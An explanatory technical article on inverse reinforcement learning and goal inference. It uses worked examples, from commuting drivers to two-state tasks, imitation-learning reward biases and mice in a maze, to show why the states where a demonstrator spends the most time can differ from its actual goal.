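# Inferring an expert's intended goal from observed behaviour, and why visit counts can mislead

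## Demonstrations, goals and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning works out what someone wants from a record of what they did, such as the route of a car, by looking for the aim that best explains it. When the aim is a single state of the world, such as a destination, the problem is called goal inference. The state where a person spent the most time may not be their goal, because getting to a goal can take longer than the time spent there. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) studies how a machine can infer goals correctly, and an October 2025 preprint of the paper gives an example: someone who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding does not enjoy flights twice as much as weddings. The flight takes longer because the wedding is far away. To infer the goal, an observer has to account for how hard each possible goal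 was to reach, which requires a model of the world and a model of how people choose.

### States, actions and time

The usual model of the world is a Markov decision process. A *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment; for a car in a small town, the junction where it stands may be description enough. An *action* $a$ is something the decision-maker can do there, such as turning right. The *dynamics* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$, and they depend only on the present state and action, never on the route that led there. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *demonstrator*, or expert, is the person or policy whose behaviour the observer records, and the record is a *trajectory* $\tau = (s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_T, a_T)$. Its probability is a product:

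$$p(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The demonstrator controls only the $\pi$ factors. The rest is geography, traffic and luck.

A *reward* function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state and action, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The *return* of a trajectory is the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy with the highest expected return.

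How a policy spends its time also has an exact definition. Zheng, Bastankhah and colleagues, in the 2026 blog post *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals*, write the *occupancy measure* as

$$p_\gamma^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, p_t^\pi(s)$$

where $p_t^\pi(s)$ is the probability that a person following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at exactly step $t$. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the shares sum to one. The definition matters because the expected return, multiplied by the same $(1-\gamma)$, equals the average reward over states drawn from the occupancy measure and actions drawn from the policy. Two policies that occupy every state-action pair equally therefore earn the same return under any reward function whatever.

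A *visit count* is the number of times a state appears in the recorded trajectories. Unlike occupancy, which averages over every trajectory a policy could produce, it depends on the particular recording, and it gives early and late steps the same weight. Discounting makes the problem in the wedding example worse, because the flight comes before the wedding. If each hour is one step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the flight takes up 0.47 of the guest's discounted time, the wedding 0.14, and whatever comes afterwards the remaining 0.39. The ratio of flight to wedding rises from two to one in the raw count to more than three to one.

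### Copying the driver, or asking where the driver is going

Suppose an observer watches a driver who leaves home each morning and comes to a crossroads. The right-hand road leads to the railway station in four minutes. The left-hand road leads there in six and passes a hospital. Nearly every morning the driver turns right.

*Behavioural cloning* learns a policy from pairs of states and actions. It is supervised learning, with "at the crossroads" as the input and "turn right" as the label, and it needs no reward function or map. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses the trajectories and some knowledge of the dynamics, such as a map or a simulator, to infer a reward function under which the driver's behaviour makes sense. That function might reward arriving at the station, penalise each minute and perhaps penalise hills. *Goal inference* is IRL with the possible rewards restricted to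 "reach goal $g$". It outputs a probability for each candidate goal, here the station and the hospital.

The difference shows when the council closes the right-hand road. The cloned policy still outputs "turn right", but an observer who has inferred that the driver wants the station can send a car by the left-hand road, even though the driver seldom took it in the recordings. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) distinguish *how* an expert solves a task from *why* the expert behaves that way, and they give changed dynamics as a case where direct imitation may fail but a recovered reward still works. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then optimise that reward, and may even do better than the demonstrator. Inferring the reward is harder than cloning and requires more assumptions, and cloning may be enough if the road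 never closes.

Plain behavioural cloning needs the expert's actions, which recordings often lack. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish demonstrations, which contain states and actions, from observations, which contain only the states passed through. The difference is small for a car, because the next junction it reaches shows which way it turned, but a video of someone kneading dough doesn't show the forces in their hands.

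Russell (1998) named the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. The observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour and sensory inputs over time, along with a model of the physical environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two of their three algorithms assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's entire policy. The third works from a finite set of trajectories, which is closer to what an observer has in practice.

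Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for inferring rewards from behaviour. One was apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill by watching someone who has it. A competent driver, for example, balances speed against safety and comfort but would struggle to write down the weight given to each. The other use was scientific. A biologist can't observe a foraging bee's reward function directly and has to reconstruct it from the bee's behaviour. Both uses rest on the idea that a reward function describes a task compactly and carries over to new circumstances. Ng and Russell also found that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, which has remained a difficulty for the field.

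### When the aim is a single state

The simplest *goal-conditioned reward* is an indicator:

$$r_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s = g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a continuous space a robot hand almost never lands on an exact point, so researchers allow some tolerance. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), a paper on robot control, gives a reward of 1 when $d(\phi(s), g) \le \varepsilon$, where $\phi(s)$ extracts the part of the state that matters for the task, $d$ measures distance and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Wantlin and colleagues instead use $(1-\gamma)\,p(s_{t+1} = g \mid s_t, a_t)$, which rewards an action in proportion to how likely it is to reach the goal at the next step.

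With the indicator as the reward, a policy's expected return for goal $g$ is its occupancy of $g$. The most visited state still need not be the goal. A demonstrator who wants $g$ chooses among the available *policies* for one that makes the occupancy of $g$ large, whereas visit counts are used to compare *states* under the one policy that the demonstrator followed. For example, the wedding guest may spend as much time at the wedding as any travel plan allows and still spend twice as long on the plane.

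The indicator reward fits the wedding example awkwardly. If nothing ends the episode, the best behaviour is to reach the goal and stay as long as possible, whereas wedding guests eventually leave. Zheng and colleagues describe an alternative, the stochastic shortest path problem, in which each step short of the goal gives a reward of −1 and the episode stops on arrival. The best behaviour is then to arrive quickly, which suits a guest or a commuter better. Goals that are met only briefly also cause a practical problem. Wantlin and colleagues point out that when the task is to toss a ball to a certain height, the last state of the recording may contain too little information about the goal.

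Assuming that the expert has a single goal makes the search much smaller. In a town of a thousand junctions, a reward function over states is a thousand real numbers, while a goal is one of a thousand labels, and an observer can assign a probability to each. The assumption also lets a machine learn how to act before the expert's goal is known. By practising on many goals, it can learn a *goal-conditioned policy* $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which takes the goal as an input and is ready to run once the observer has inferred $g$. Contrastive IRL, the method of Wantlin and colleagues, relies on this.

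Describing behaviour by a goal alone leaves out tasks that have no destination. A night guard who circles four checkpoints visits each of them equally often and walks away from whichever one the observer names as the goal. A driver who wants to hold 50 kilometres an hour passes through many places without aiming at any of them. Such cases fit only if the observer enlarges the goal space. If the state includes speed and $\phi$ picks it out, "50 kilometres an hour" becomes a goal that the driver can reach and stay at. For the guard, the state would need to contain the time since the last visit to each checkpoint, and the goal would be to keep the longest of those times below, say, an hour.

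Wantlin and colleagues tried this kind of repair on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. They trained experts to run forward, jump and flip, using rewards that don't specify a goal state, and then inferred goals over the position of the robot's torso and its linear and angular velocity. Policies aimed at those goals still fell short of the experts, but by less than policies from two earlier imitation methods. This is decent evidence that goals can summarise more than destinations. But someone had to decide to include velocity in the goal space, and an observer who leaves out the quantity the demonstrator cares about will still infer a goal, but it will be wrong.

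In principle, any reward-maximising problem can be turned into one of reaching a single goal state. Zheng and colleagues show how to do this by adding two states that the agent cannot leave, a success state $g_+$ and a failure state $g_-$. They rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the process then continues as before with probability $\gamma$, jumps to $g_+$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\,r(s,a)$, and otherwise jumps to $g_-$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 0.5, each step has a 5 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of failure. The probability of ending in $g_+$ equals $(1-\gamma)$ times the expected return in the original problem, so the same policy is best for both problems.

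The theorem gives an observer very little. After the conversion, every demonstrator has the same goal, $g_+$, and the difference between the station-goer and the hospital visitor lies in the transition probabilities, which the observer now doesn't know. The conversion also didn't make learning easier in the paper's main test, a grid of 48 squares with a cliff along one side. A standard algorithm working on the original rewards soon succeeded every time, while four goal-reaching and shortest-path algorithms struggled on the converted version. The single-goal assumption is useful when the goals are states that the observer could have listed beforehand.

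### Demonstrators who do not always choose best

The remaining ingredient is a model of choice. The strictest one has the demonstrator always take the best action, and it is brittle: one morning on the left-hand road would prove that the driver was not going to the station. Most work in the field softens this with the *softmax choice model*, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

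$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a')\big)}$$

$Q_g(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursuing $g$ as well as possible. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the model approaches the strict one.

At the crossroads, suppose each minute of driving has a reward of $-1$, with no discounting. For a driver who wants the station, turning right has a value of $-4$ and turning left $-6$. With $\beta = 1$, the right turn is $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the left, so its probability is 0.88. The driver therefore takes the slow road about one morning in eight. The probability of turning right falls to 0.73 with $\beta = 0.5$ and rises above 0.99 with $\beta = 3$. A left turn is now quantifiable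 evidence against the station being the goal, and its strength depends on $\beta$.

The probability depends only on the difference between the values. A driver choosing between 40 and 42 minutes therefore turns right with the same probability of 0.88, which is hard to believe of real commuters, who would probably care less about two minutes on a long trip. The formula can also be justified without assuming mistakes. Wantlin and colleagues, following earlier work on maximum entropy, assume a demonstrator who maximises return plus a bonus for keeping choices random. The best policy is again a softmax, with $1/\beta$ as the size of the bonus, but $Q_g$ now includes future randomness bonuses. The occasional left turn is then part of what the driver is optimising, and the value of being at the crossroads depends on how many good routes lead on from it.

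## What visit counts measure and when they mislead

The simplest way to work out what someone wants is to add up where they spent their time. *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, a study in which people rated the likes and dislikes of an agent, includes this rule as the simplest of its models of how such ratings might come about. It scores each feature of the environment by

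$$r_i = \sum_t f_i(s_t)$$

where $f_i(s_t)$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present in the state at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The score is a visit count, and it measures preference only if the agent spends more time in the states it prefers. A world with two states is enough to make that assumption fail.

### A goal that takes several tries

Wantlin and colleagues give the example in an appendix. An agent starts in state $s_1$ and has two actions. Action $a_1$ keeps it there, while $a_2$ moves it to $s_2$ with probability one half and otherwise leaves it in $s_1$. State $s_2$ is *absorbing*, meaning the agent can never leave it. The demonstrator wants to reach $s_2$, so it chooses $a_2$ until it gets there.

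After $t$ steps, the demonstrator is still in $s_1$ with probability $(1/2)^t$. Putting this into the definition of the occupancy measure gives a geometric series:

$$p_\gamma(s_1) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)^t = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma/2}$$

The remaining share, $(\gamma/2)/(1-\gamma/2)$, belongs to $s_2$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the demonstrator spends two thirds of its discounted time in $s_1$ and one third in the goal. State $s_1$ leads whenever $1-\gamma$ is greater than $\gamma/2$, that is, whenever $\gamma$ is below 2/3. (One line of the paper's derivation has a plus sign where $(1-\gamma)$ should multiply the series, but the result is right.)

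The demonstrator's choice of $a_2$ is still evidence that its goal is $s_2$. Always choosing $a_1$ would have kept it in $s_1$ all the time, so an agent that wanted $s_1$ would lose a third of its time there by choosing $a_2$. Bayes' rule can turn this evidence into odds. A machine that took the visit shares, 2/3 and 1/3, as the rewards of the two states would choose $a_1$ and never leave $s_1$. Wantlin and colleagues built the example as an objection to the forward-backward representation (FB), a pretrained model that infers rewards from an expert's visits in roughly this way.

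Short recordings have the same effect even without discounting. In a recording of three moments, the demonstrator spends an average of 1.75 in $s_1$ and 1.25 in $s_2$. With four moments, the averages are 1.875 and 2.125. The average for $s_2$ remains higher in longer recordings because the average for $s_1$ never exceeds two.

A discount factor below 2/3 is unusual. Researchers often use 0.99, at which $s_1$ gets only 2 per cent of the time and the most-visited state is the right one. But the threshold of 2/3 assumes an even chance of success. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the share of $s_1$ becomes $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma(1-p))$, and $s_1$ has the highest count whenever $\gamma < 1/(1+p)$, a threshold that rises as $p$ falls.

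| Chance of success per try | Average number of tries | $s_1$ leads if $\gamma$ is below | Share of $s_1$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Share of $s_1$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.667 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.909 | 53% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.990 | 92% | 50.3% |

If a goal is hard enough to reach, the demonstrator spends less time there than at the place where they keep trying. This holds for any discount factor below 1, so the example doesn't depend on heavy discounting.

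### Why time collects in the wrong place

Repeated failure is one of several reasons for such a gap. A climber who falls from the same move nine times and gets past it on the tenth attempt has started from the ledge below ten times and reached the summit once, as in the two-state example with $p = 0.1$.

A long journey can also have a higher visit count than its destination, as the wedding guest's flight does, but this depends largely on how the observer divides the world into states. If "on the plane" is a single state, its count includes all six hours of the flight, compared with three hours for the wedding. If the states are squares of ground 100 kilometres across, a plane flying at 900 kilometres an hour spends less than seven minutes over each, so the wedding's count is much higher than that of any square along the route.

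A finer map helps less when traffic is slow. Suppose a driver takes fifteen minutes to get through 200 metres of roadworks and then stops for three minutes outside a school. Even if the observer divides the roadworks into four 50-metre stretches, the driver spends nearly four minutes in each, which is longer than the stop at the school.

Recordings that stop too early can leave out the goal. A dashboard camera that keeps only the first ten minutes of each trip will never show a destination 25 minutes away. In the two-state example, a recording of three moments contains no visit to $s_2$ a quarter of the time. Even a complete recording will contain no visit to some goals, for instance when the demonstrator points at something but never goes there.

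Visit counts can also mislead when every route crosses the same place. Suppose a family lives on an island with one bridge and makes ten round trips to the mainland in a week, five to the school and the rest to various shops. They cross the bridge twenty times but visit the school only five times, and recording another year of trips would widen the gap. The observer needs to compare what the family would do under each possible goal. They would cross the bridge whether they were going to the school or to the shops, so a crossing doesn't help tell these destinations apart.

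Research on *subgoals* used a similar comparison for a different purpose. A subgoal is an intermediate state that a learning agent practises reaching because it will be useful later, such as the doorway between two rooms. Frequently visited states are natural candidates, but they include the corner where every episode begins. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning using Diverse Density*, compared successful trajectories with unsuccessful ones and looked for states that the successful ones had in common and the unsuccessful ones lacked. The starting corner appears in both groups, so it scores badly. The doorway scores well if the agent must go through it to succeed and its failures mostly consist of wandering around the first room. A state's score depends mainly on whether trajectories contain it, so an agent can't raise the score much by lingering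 there. The method also let the designer rule out states in advance.

McGovern and Barto wanted to find places that every successful path crosses, such as a doorway between rooms, because an agent that can reach the doorway quickly will learn other tasks in the same rooms faster. But the same doorway misleads an observer trying to infer the agent's goal, because the agent only wants to get through it and would presumably ignore it if the wall were gone.

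### Episodes that end on arrival

Many recordings stop when the expert reaches the goal. A delivery company's log might have forty rows for the drive and one for the customer's address, because the driver closes the job on arrival. The goal appears once per trip, just like any junction on the way. It may not appear at all if the log includes only states in which the driver took an action.

Adversarial imitation learning methods train a classifier, the *discriminator*, to tell the expert's moves from a learner's. The learner gets a higher reward for moves that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The reward is often $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a move came from the expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that this reward is never negative, while the usual implementations implicitly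 give zero reward after an episode ends. Finishing the task therefore ends the positive rewards, so the learner earns more by delaying the finish.

They illustrate this with three states. The expert goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Suppose the learner goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$, back to $s_1$, to $s_2$ again and then to the goal. The move from $s_1$ to $s_2$ makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the learner's, so the best possible discriminator gives it $D = 1/2$. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the learner's, so it gets $D = 2/3$. The backward move never occurs in the demonstrations and gets a reward of about zero. With base-10 logarithms, which the paper's numbers imply, the rewards are 0.30 for moving to $s_2$ and 0.48 for moving to the goal. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's direct route earns 0.77 and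 the detour earns 1.06. The direct route would earn more only if the first reward were at most about 2 per cent of the second, but it is 63 per cent.

Changing the sign of the reward creates the opposite problem. The reward $\log D$ is never positive, so it penalises every step and encourages the learner to end the episode as soon as possible, even by falling over.

The correction is to go on recording after the end. Kostrikov and colleagues add an artificial absorbing state to every trajectory that has really terminated, both the expert's and the learner's, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it as for any other state. The return from the last step $T$ is then

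$$R_T = r(s_T,a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r(s_{\text{abs}})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r(s_{\text{abs}})$ is the learned reward for being finished. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so a small reward for being finished outweighs a good many steps of dawdling. (In practice they let the learning algorithm work this value out step by step, because plugging in the formula made training much less stable.)

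The correction made a large difference in their tests with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to reach one of three blocks quickly, or push one block up against another, and it learned from 600 demonstrations by people wearing virtual-reality headsets. Learning with the positive reward failed completely without the correction, but with it the arm soon learned to imitate the demonstrations, even though they were noisy.

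Another of their experiments shows that a good score can be misleading. They replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for everything, and used it to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task rewards it for staying up. This gave Hopper a constant positive reward for as long as the episode continued, which was enough for it to reach about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning without using any demonstrations.

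The same device corrects a visit count. If a trip takes ten steps and the observer treats the traveller as staying at the destination from then on, the destination gets 90 per cent of the discounted time at $\gamma = 0.99$. However, the observer has to know that the episode ended because the demonstrator had arrived. If the recording ended because of a flat battery, padding it would credit the extra time to the last place recorded. The absorbing state of Kostrikov and colleagues also contains only a marker for "finished", with every other coordinate set to zero. That is enough for teaching a robot to finish, but an observer who wants to know *where* the demonstrator was going has to keep the final location attached.

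### When counting works

Counting is a sound method for a single choice with no later consequences. Suppose someone eats in the same canteen a hundred times and takes the soup 60 times, the pasta 30 times and the salad 10 times. With no future to consider, $Q$ in the softmax choice model is just the reward of the dish, $r(a)$. Taking logarithms with $\beta = 1$ gives

$$\log \pi(a) = r(a) - \log \sum_{a'} \exp(r(a'))$$

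The last term is the same for every dish, so log frequency equals reward plus a constant. The soup's reward is therefore 0.69 higher than the pasta's ($\log 2$) and 1.79 higher than the salad's ($\log 6$). The raw counts don't mean that the diner likes soup six times as much as salad, because the reward scale has no natural zero. The method also requires every dish to be available each time. If the soup runs out on half the days, its count drops even though the diner likes it as much as before.

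Counts also work when the demonstrator can stay at the goal and the observer watches for long enough. If the demonstrator takes 40 steps on average to reach the goal and then stays put, a recording of more than 80 steps contains, on average, more visits to the goal than to all other states combined. Many standard test tasks let the demonstrator stay at the goal. Wantlin and colleagues note that in three of their simulated environments (a walking robot, a reaching arm and a pushing arm) the agents can reach every possible goal and remain there. In such tasks, taking the last recorded state as the goal can be a strong baseline, though it would fail for a brief goal such as the top of a jump.

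### What delayed consequences change

Most actions matter because of where they lead. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, start from the same softmax model and show what the frequencies measure in that case. For two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state, the difference in log frequency equals the difference in $Q$, which includes whatever follows the action. To get back to the immediate rewards, the observer has to subtract the future:

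$$r(s,a) - r(s,b) = \log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)} - \gamma\,\big(V_a - V_b\big)$$

Here $V_a$ is the expected value of the state that action $a$ leads to. When $\gamma = 0$, the last term is zero, which leaves the canteen formula.

The future term can make the action with the lower immediate reward the more frequent one. The driver heading for the station turns right 7.4 times as often as left, a difference of 2 in log frequency. Suppose the right-hand road begins with a three-minute stretch to the next junction, leaving one minute to go, while the left-hand road begins with a one-minute stretch and leaves five. At $-1$ per minute, the first stretch on the right is worse by 2 units, but the driver usually turns right because the next junction is worth 4 units more. An observer who read the log frequencies as immediate reward would wrongly conclude that the driver likes the first stretch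 on the right better by 2 units.

Given the choice model, the frequencies still measure how good each action is overall. But the value of the next junction depends on the map and the destination, which the observer doesn't know. An IRL method therefore has to either try out a reward function, work out how someone with that reward would behave, and compare the result with the record, or solve the equations for all the states together. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* gives a small demonstration in a maze with a reward in only one corner. The method looks for the reward at each location that makes the agent's recorded choices most probable. As with the closed road, the recovered reward still predicts the agent's path after someone moves the walls.

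### Mice in a labyrinth

Animals are a useful test because nobody programmed their rewards. Much of the evidence on mice comes from one experiment, reported in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Mice were free to roam a branching maze, and each made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour. After only ten rewards, they could make a correct ten-bit choice, equivalent to picking the right option out of 1,024.

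Twenty mice, in two groups of ten, each spent seven hours in the dark, 127-node maze. One group was thirsty and could find water at the end of one branch. The other had free access to water beforehand and found none in the maze. At each node, a mouse could turn left, turn right, reverse or stay. The two groups make a good control because a sensible method should show that the water port attracts only the thirsty mice.

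Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, fitted rewards to 200 trips by the thirsty mice and 207 by the others. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of a few maps of the maze, with weights that drift from second to second. For the thirsty mice, the method recovered one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at the entrance, where the mice had their home. The water port was worth more than home at the start of a trip, but home was worth more after about six seconds. For the other mice, the reward where the water port would have been was almost the same as the maze average. These mice had a home map and an "explore" map, which gave many parts of the maze some reward and the home port a very low one.

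The rewards fitted to each group predicted held-out trips far better than a single fixed reward did. However, each mouse made over a hundred trips, so the 200 selected trips are less than a fifth of the thirsty group's total. The researchers chose them by clustering for similarity, which also removed roughly the first 25 trips of each animal. The results therefore describe practised mice making fairly similar trips. The explore map also has its highest value at a node close to home. Most trips into a branching maze cross the junctions near its entrance, so that value may partly reflect how often mice passed through the node.

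Zhu and colleagues analysed the same trips and compared where the mice spent their time with their inferred aims. They assumed that a mouse switches abruptly between a small number of intentions, each with its own reward function. For the thirsty mice, a model with two intentions scored best on a measure that penalises extra parameters. The researchers called these intentions "thirsty" and "tired". Under the thirsty intention, the inferred policy was to take the best route to the water port, where the mice spent the most time. Under the tired intention, the policy was to return to the entrance and stay there, and the mice spent the most time at the entrance.

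In this maze, counting would have given the right answer, provided that the observer first separated the thirsty moments from the tired ones. This is weaker support for counting than it may seem, because the separation came from the IRL model, so the occupancies aren't independent of the rewards they agree with. The maps of time and reward were also compared without a statistic for how closely they match across the 127 nodes. And a mouse can stay as long as it likes at both the port and the entrance, which is the condition under which counts should work anyway.

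The water supply complicates that last point because, as *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), a later analysis of the thirsty mice, notes, a mouse could collect water at most once every 90 seconds. The value of being at the port therefore depended on when the mouse had last drunk. This makes time at the port a poor measure of how much the mouse wanted water, and so is any reward that depends on location alone. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) had already allowed for this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors*. In their model, SWIRL, the chance of switching to another goal depends on where the mouse is, and the reward can depend on the states it has recently passed through. The 2026 model also learns how much of the past matters, and it predicted held-out behaviour somewhat better, with a log-likelihood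 of −0.65 against −0.73 for SWIRL (closer to zero is better).

Most earlier work on animals used a single reward function throughout. Ke and colleagues list studies of worms moving through temperature gradients, migrating shearwaters, rats in a square arena and flocks of pigeons. Some still found differences that make biological sense, such as those between fed and unfed worms, or between the routes that male and female shearwaters prefer. But when an animal goes out for water and then heads home, a single reward function averages over the two goals, and so does a single visit count.

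In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied IRL to mice catching crickets and found a small set of objectives that the mice switched between during a hunt. An observer would learn little about the hunt from counting where in the arena a mouse spent its time, because the cricket keeps moving. For a useful count, the observer would have to define the state by the mouse's position relative to the cricket, which would already require a good idea of what the mouse was after.

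## Matching an expert's visits and treating them as reward

A learner can use an expert's recorded visits in two ways. It can *match* them by looking for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did, or it can treat them as reward and look for the policy that collects the most. In the second case, if the expert spent a third of the time in a state, each step the learner spends there gives a reward of one third. The two methods use the same data but can produce opposite behaviour.

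In the two-state example with $\gamma = 0.5$, the demonstrator spends two thirds of its discounted time in $s_1$, where it keeps trying, and one third in its goal, $s_2$. Suppose a learner in $s_1$ chooses the trying action $a_2$ with probability $q$. Its share of $s_1$ is then $2/(2+q)$, which equals two thirds only when $q = 1$, so matching the shares reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. If the shares are instead used as rewards, a learner that never leaves $s_1$ earns 0.67 per step. The demonstrator's own policy earns only $\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3} = 0.56$, so it scores worse than a policy that never reaches the goal.

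A learner trained to match an expert's visits does worse if it visits a state more often than the expert did. If it is instead rewarded for each visit, every extra visit adds reward, so it stays in the highest-reward state where it can remain.

### Matching averages of features

Most worlds have too many states to match one by one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning*, match a short list of *features* instead. For a car, the features $\phi(s)$ might be its speed, its lane and its distance from the car in front. A policy's *feature expectations* are the discounted totals that it collects on average:

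$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

Suppose the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, $r(s) = w^\top\phi(s)$, with weights that the observer doesn't know. The expected return of any policy is then $w^\top\mu(\pi)$. If the weight vector has length at most 1, the gap between learner and expert satisfies

$$|w^\top\mu(\pi) - w^\top\mu_E| \le \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert$$

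where $\mu_E$ stands for the expert's feature expectations. If the learner's totals differ from the expert's by 0.3 on one feature and 0.4 on another, the right-hand side is 0.5. The learner's return is therefore within 0.5 of the expert's, whatever the expert wanted from those features.

To find such a policy, the algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert beats all the learner's policies so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy to do well under those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a small advantage. The learner may have to mix several of the policies it found, for example by picking one at random at the start of each episode.

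The weights from the last round may differ from the expert's. They reflect what the learner was still getting wrong, so an observer can't infer the expert's goal from them. The guarantee also covers only the listed features. If the expert cares about passing the hospital but no feature records it, a learner can match the expert's total for every listed feature and still take a road that doesn't pass it.

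### Matching with a classifier

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaces the fixed list of features with a discriminator, the kind of classifier whose trouble with finished episodes the previous section described. The discriminator classifies state-action pairs, and its training alternates with the learner's.

With enough data, the best discriminator assigns each pair the value

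$$D(s,a) = \frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a) + d_\pi(s,a)}$$

where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. Apply the same formula to the states of the two-state example, starting with a learner that never leaves $s_1$. Its value for $s_1$ is $0.67/(0.67+1) = 0.4$, and its value for $s_2$ is 1, because only the expert goes there. The learner now earns more for reaching $s_2$. Once it tries as often as the demonstrator, both values are 0.5 and it has no reason to change further.

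The expert visits $s_1$ more often than $s_2$ throughout. The reward still directs the learner to $s_2$ at first because it compares the expert's visits with the learner's, and the learner hasn't visited $s_2$ yet. A fixed reward doesn't adjust to the learner's visits in this way. The drawback of an adjusting reward is that the learner has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem for each demonstration.

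### Whether the record includes actions

Ho and Ermon's discriminator sees actions as well as states, which makes the match much tighter. The reason is an identity that Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, use in one of their proofs:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\, d_\pi(s)$$

Dividing the state-action occupancy by the state occupancy $d_\pi(s)$ gives the policy. If a driver is at a crossroads 20 per cent of the time, and is there and turning right 17.6 per cent of the time, the driver turns right at the crossroads with probability 0.88. Two policies with the same state-action occupancy therefore act identically in every state they visit. In unvisited states both occupancies are zero, so the division is undefined.

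State occupancy alone may not determine the policy. *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states. One policy switches states at every step, while the other stays where it is. If both starting states are equally likely, each policy spends half its time in each state on average, so comparing these averages cannot distinguish the two policies.

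Comparing the policies from each starting state separates them. From $s_1$ with $\gamma = 0.9$, the swapping policy spends 53 per cent of its discounted time in $s_1$, and the other spends all of it there. Pirotta and colleagues therefore compare future visits from every state along the expert's trajectory, and report that this made their matching methods more robust. Recording pairs of successive states would also distinguish these policies, without requiring a record of actions.

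### Following a demonstration one state at a time

A machine that can reach any given goal has a simpler option than matching the expert's visits. It can treat the demonstration as a list of goals and reach them in order. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) argue in *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* that this is short-sighted when each goal describes only part of a state.

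Suppose the demonstration shows where a cube should be at two moments and leaves out the robot arm. The fastest way to get the cube to the first position may be to throw it there, but then the arm can't reach the cube to move it to the second.

Rupf and colleagues prove this with a small example. An agent at position 0 has to visit position 1 and then position 2. One action takes it to position 1 in a single step, but to a version of position 1 from which it can't reach position 2. The other action sometimes fails and leaves the agent at position 0, but when it works, the agent can continue to position 2. If this action fails half the time, reaching position 1 takes two steps on average. An agent that aims only to reach position 1 quickly therefore takes the one-step route and never reaches position 2, however well it was trained. The problem disappears if the demonstration specifies full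 states, because the two versions of position 1 are then different goals.

An alternative, ZILOT, matches the whole distribution of visits at once. It measures the mismatch by *optimal transport*, the least total cost of moving one distribution onto another. Suppose cost is distance in metres and the expert's cube was at 0, 1 and 2 metres. A learner's cube at 0.1, 1.1 and 2.1 metres has an average cost of 0.1, although it never visits exactly the same points. A cube left at 0 metres has an average cost of 1, so the learner gains nothing by leaving it at one demonstrated position.

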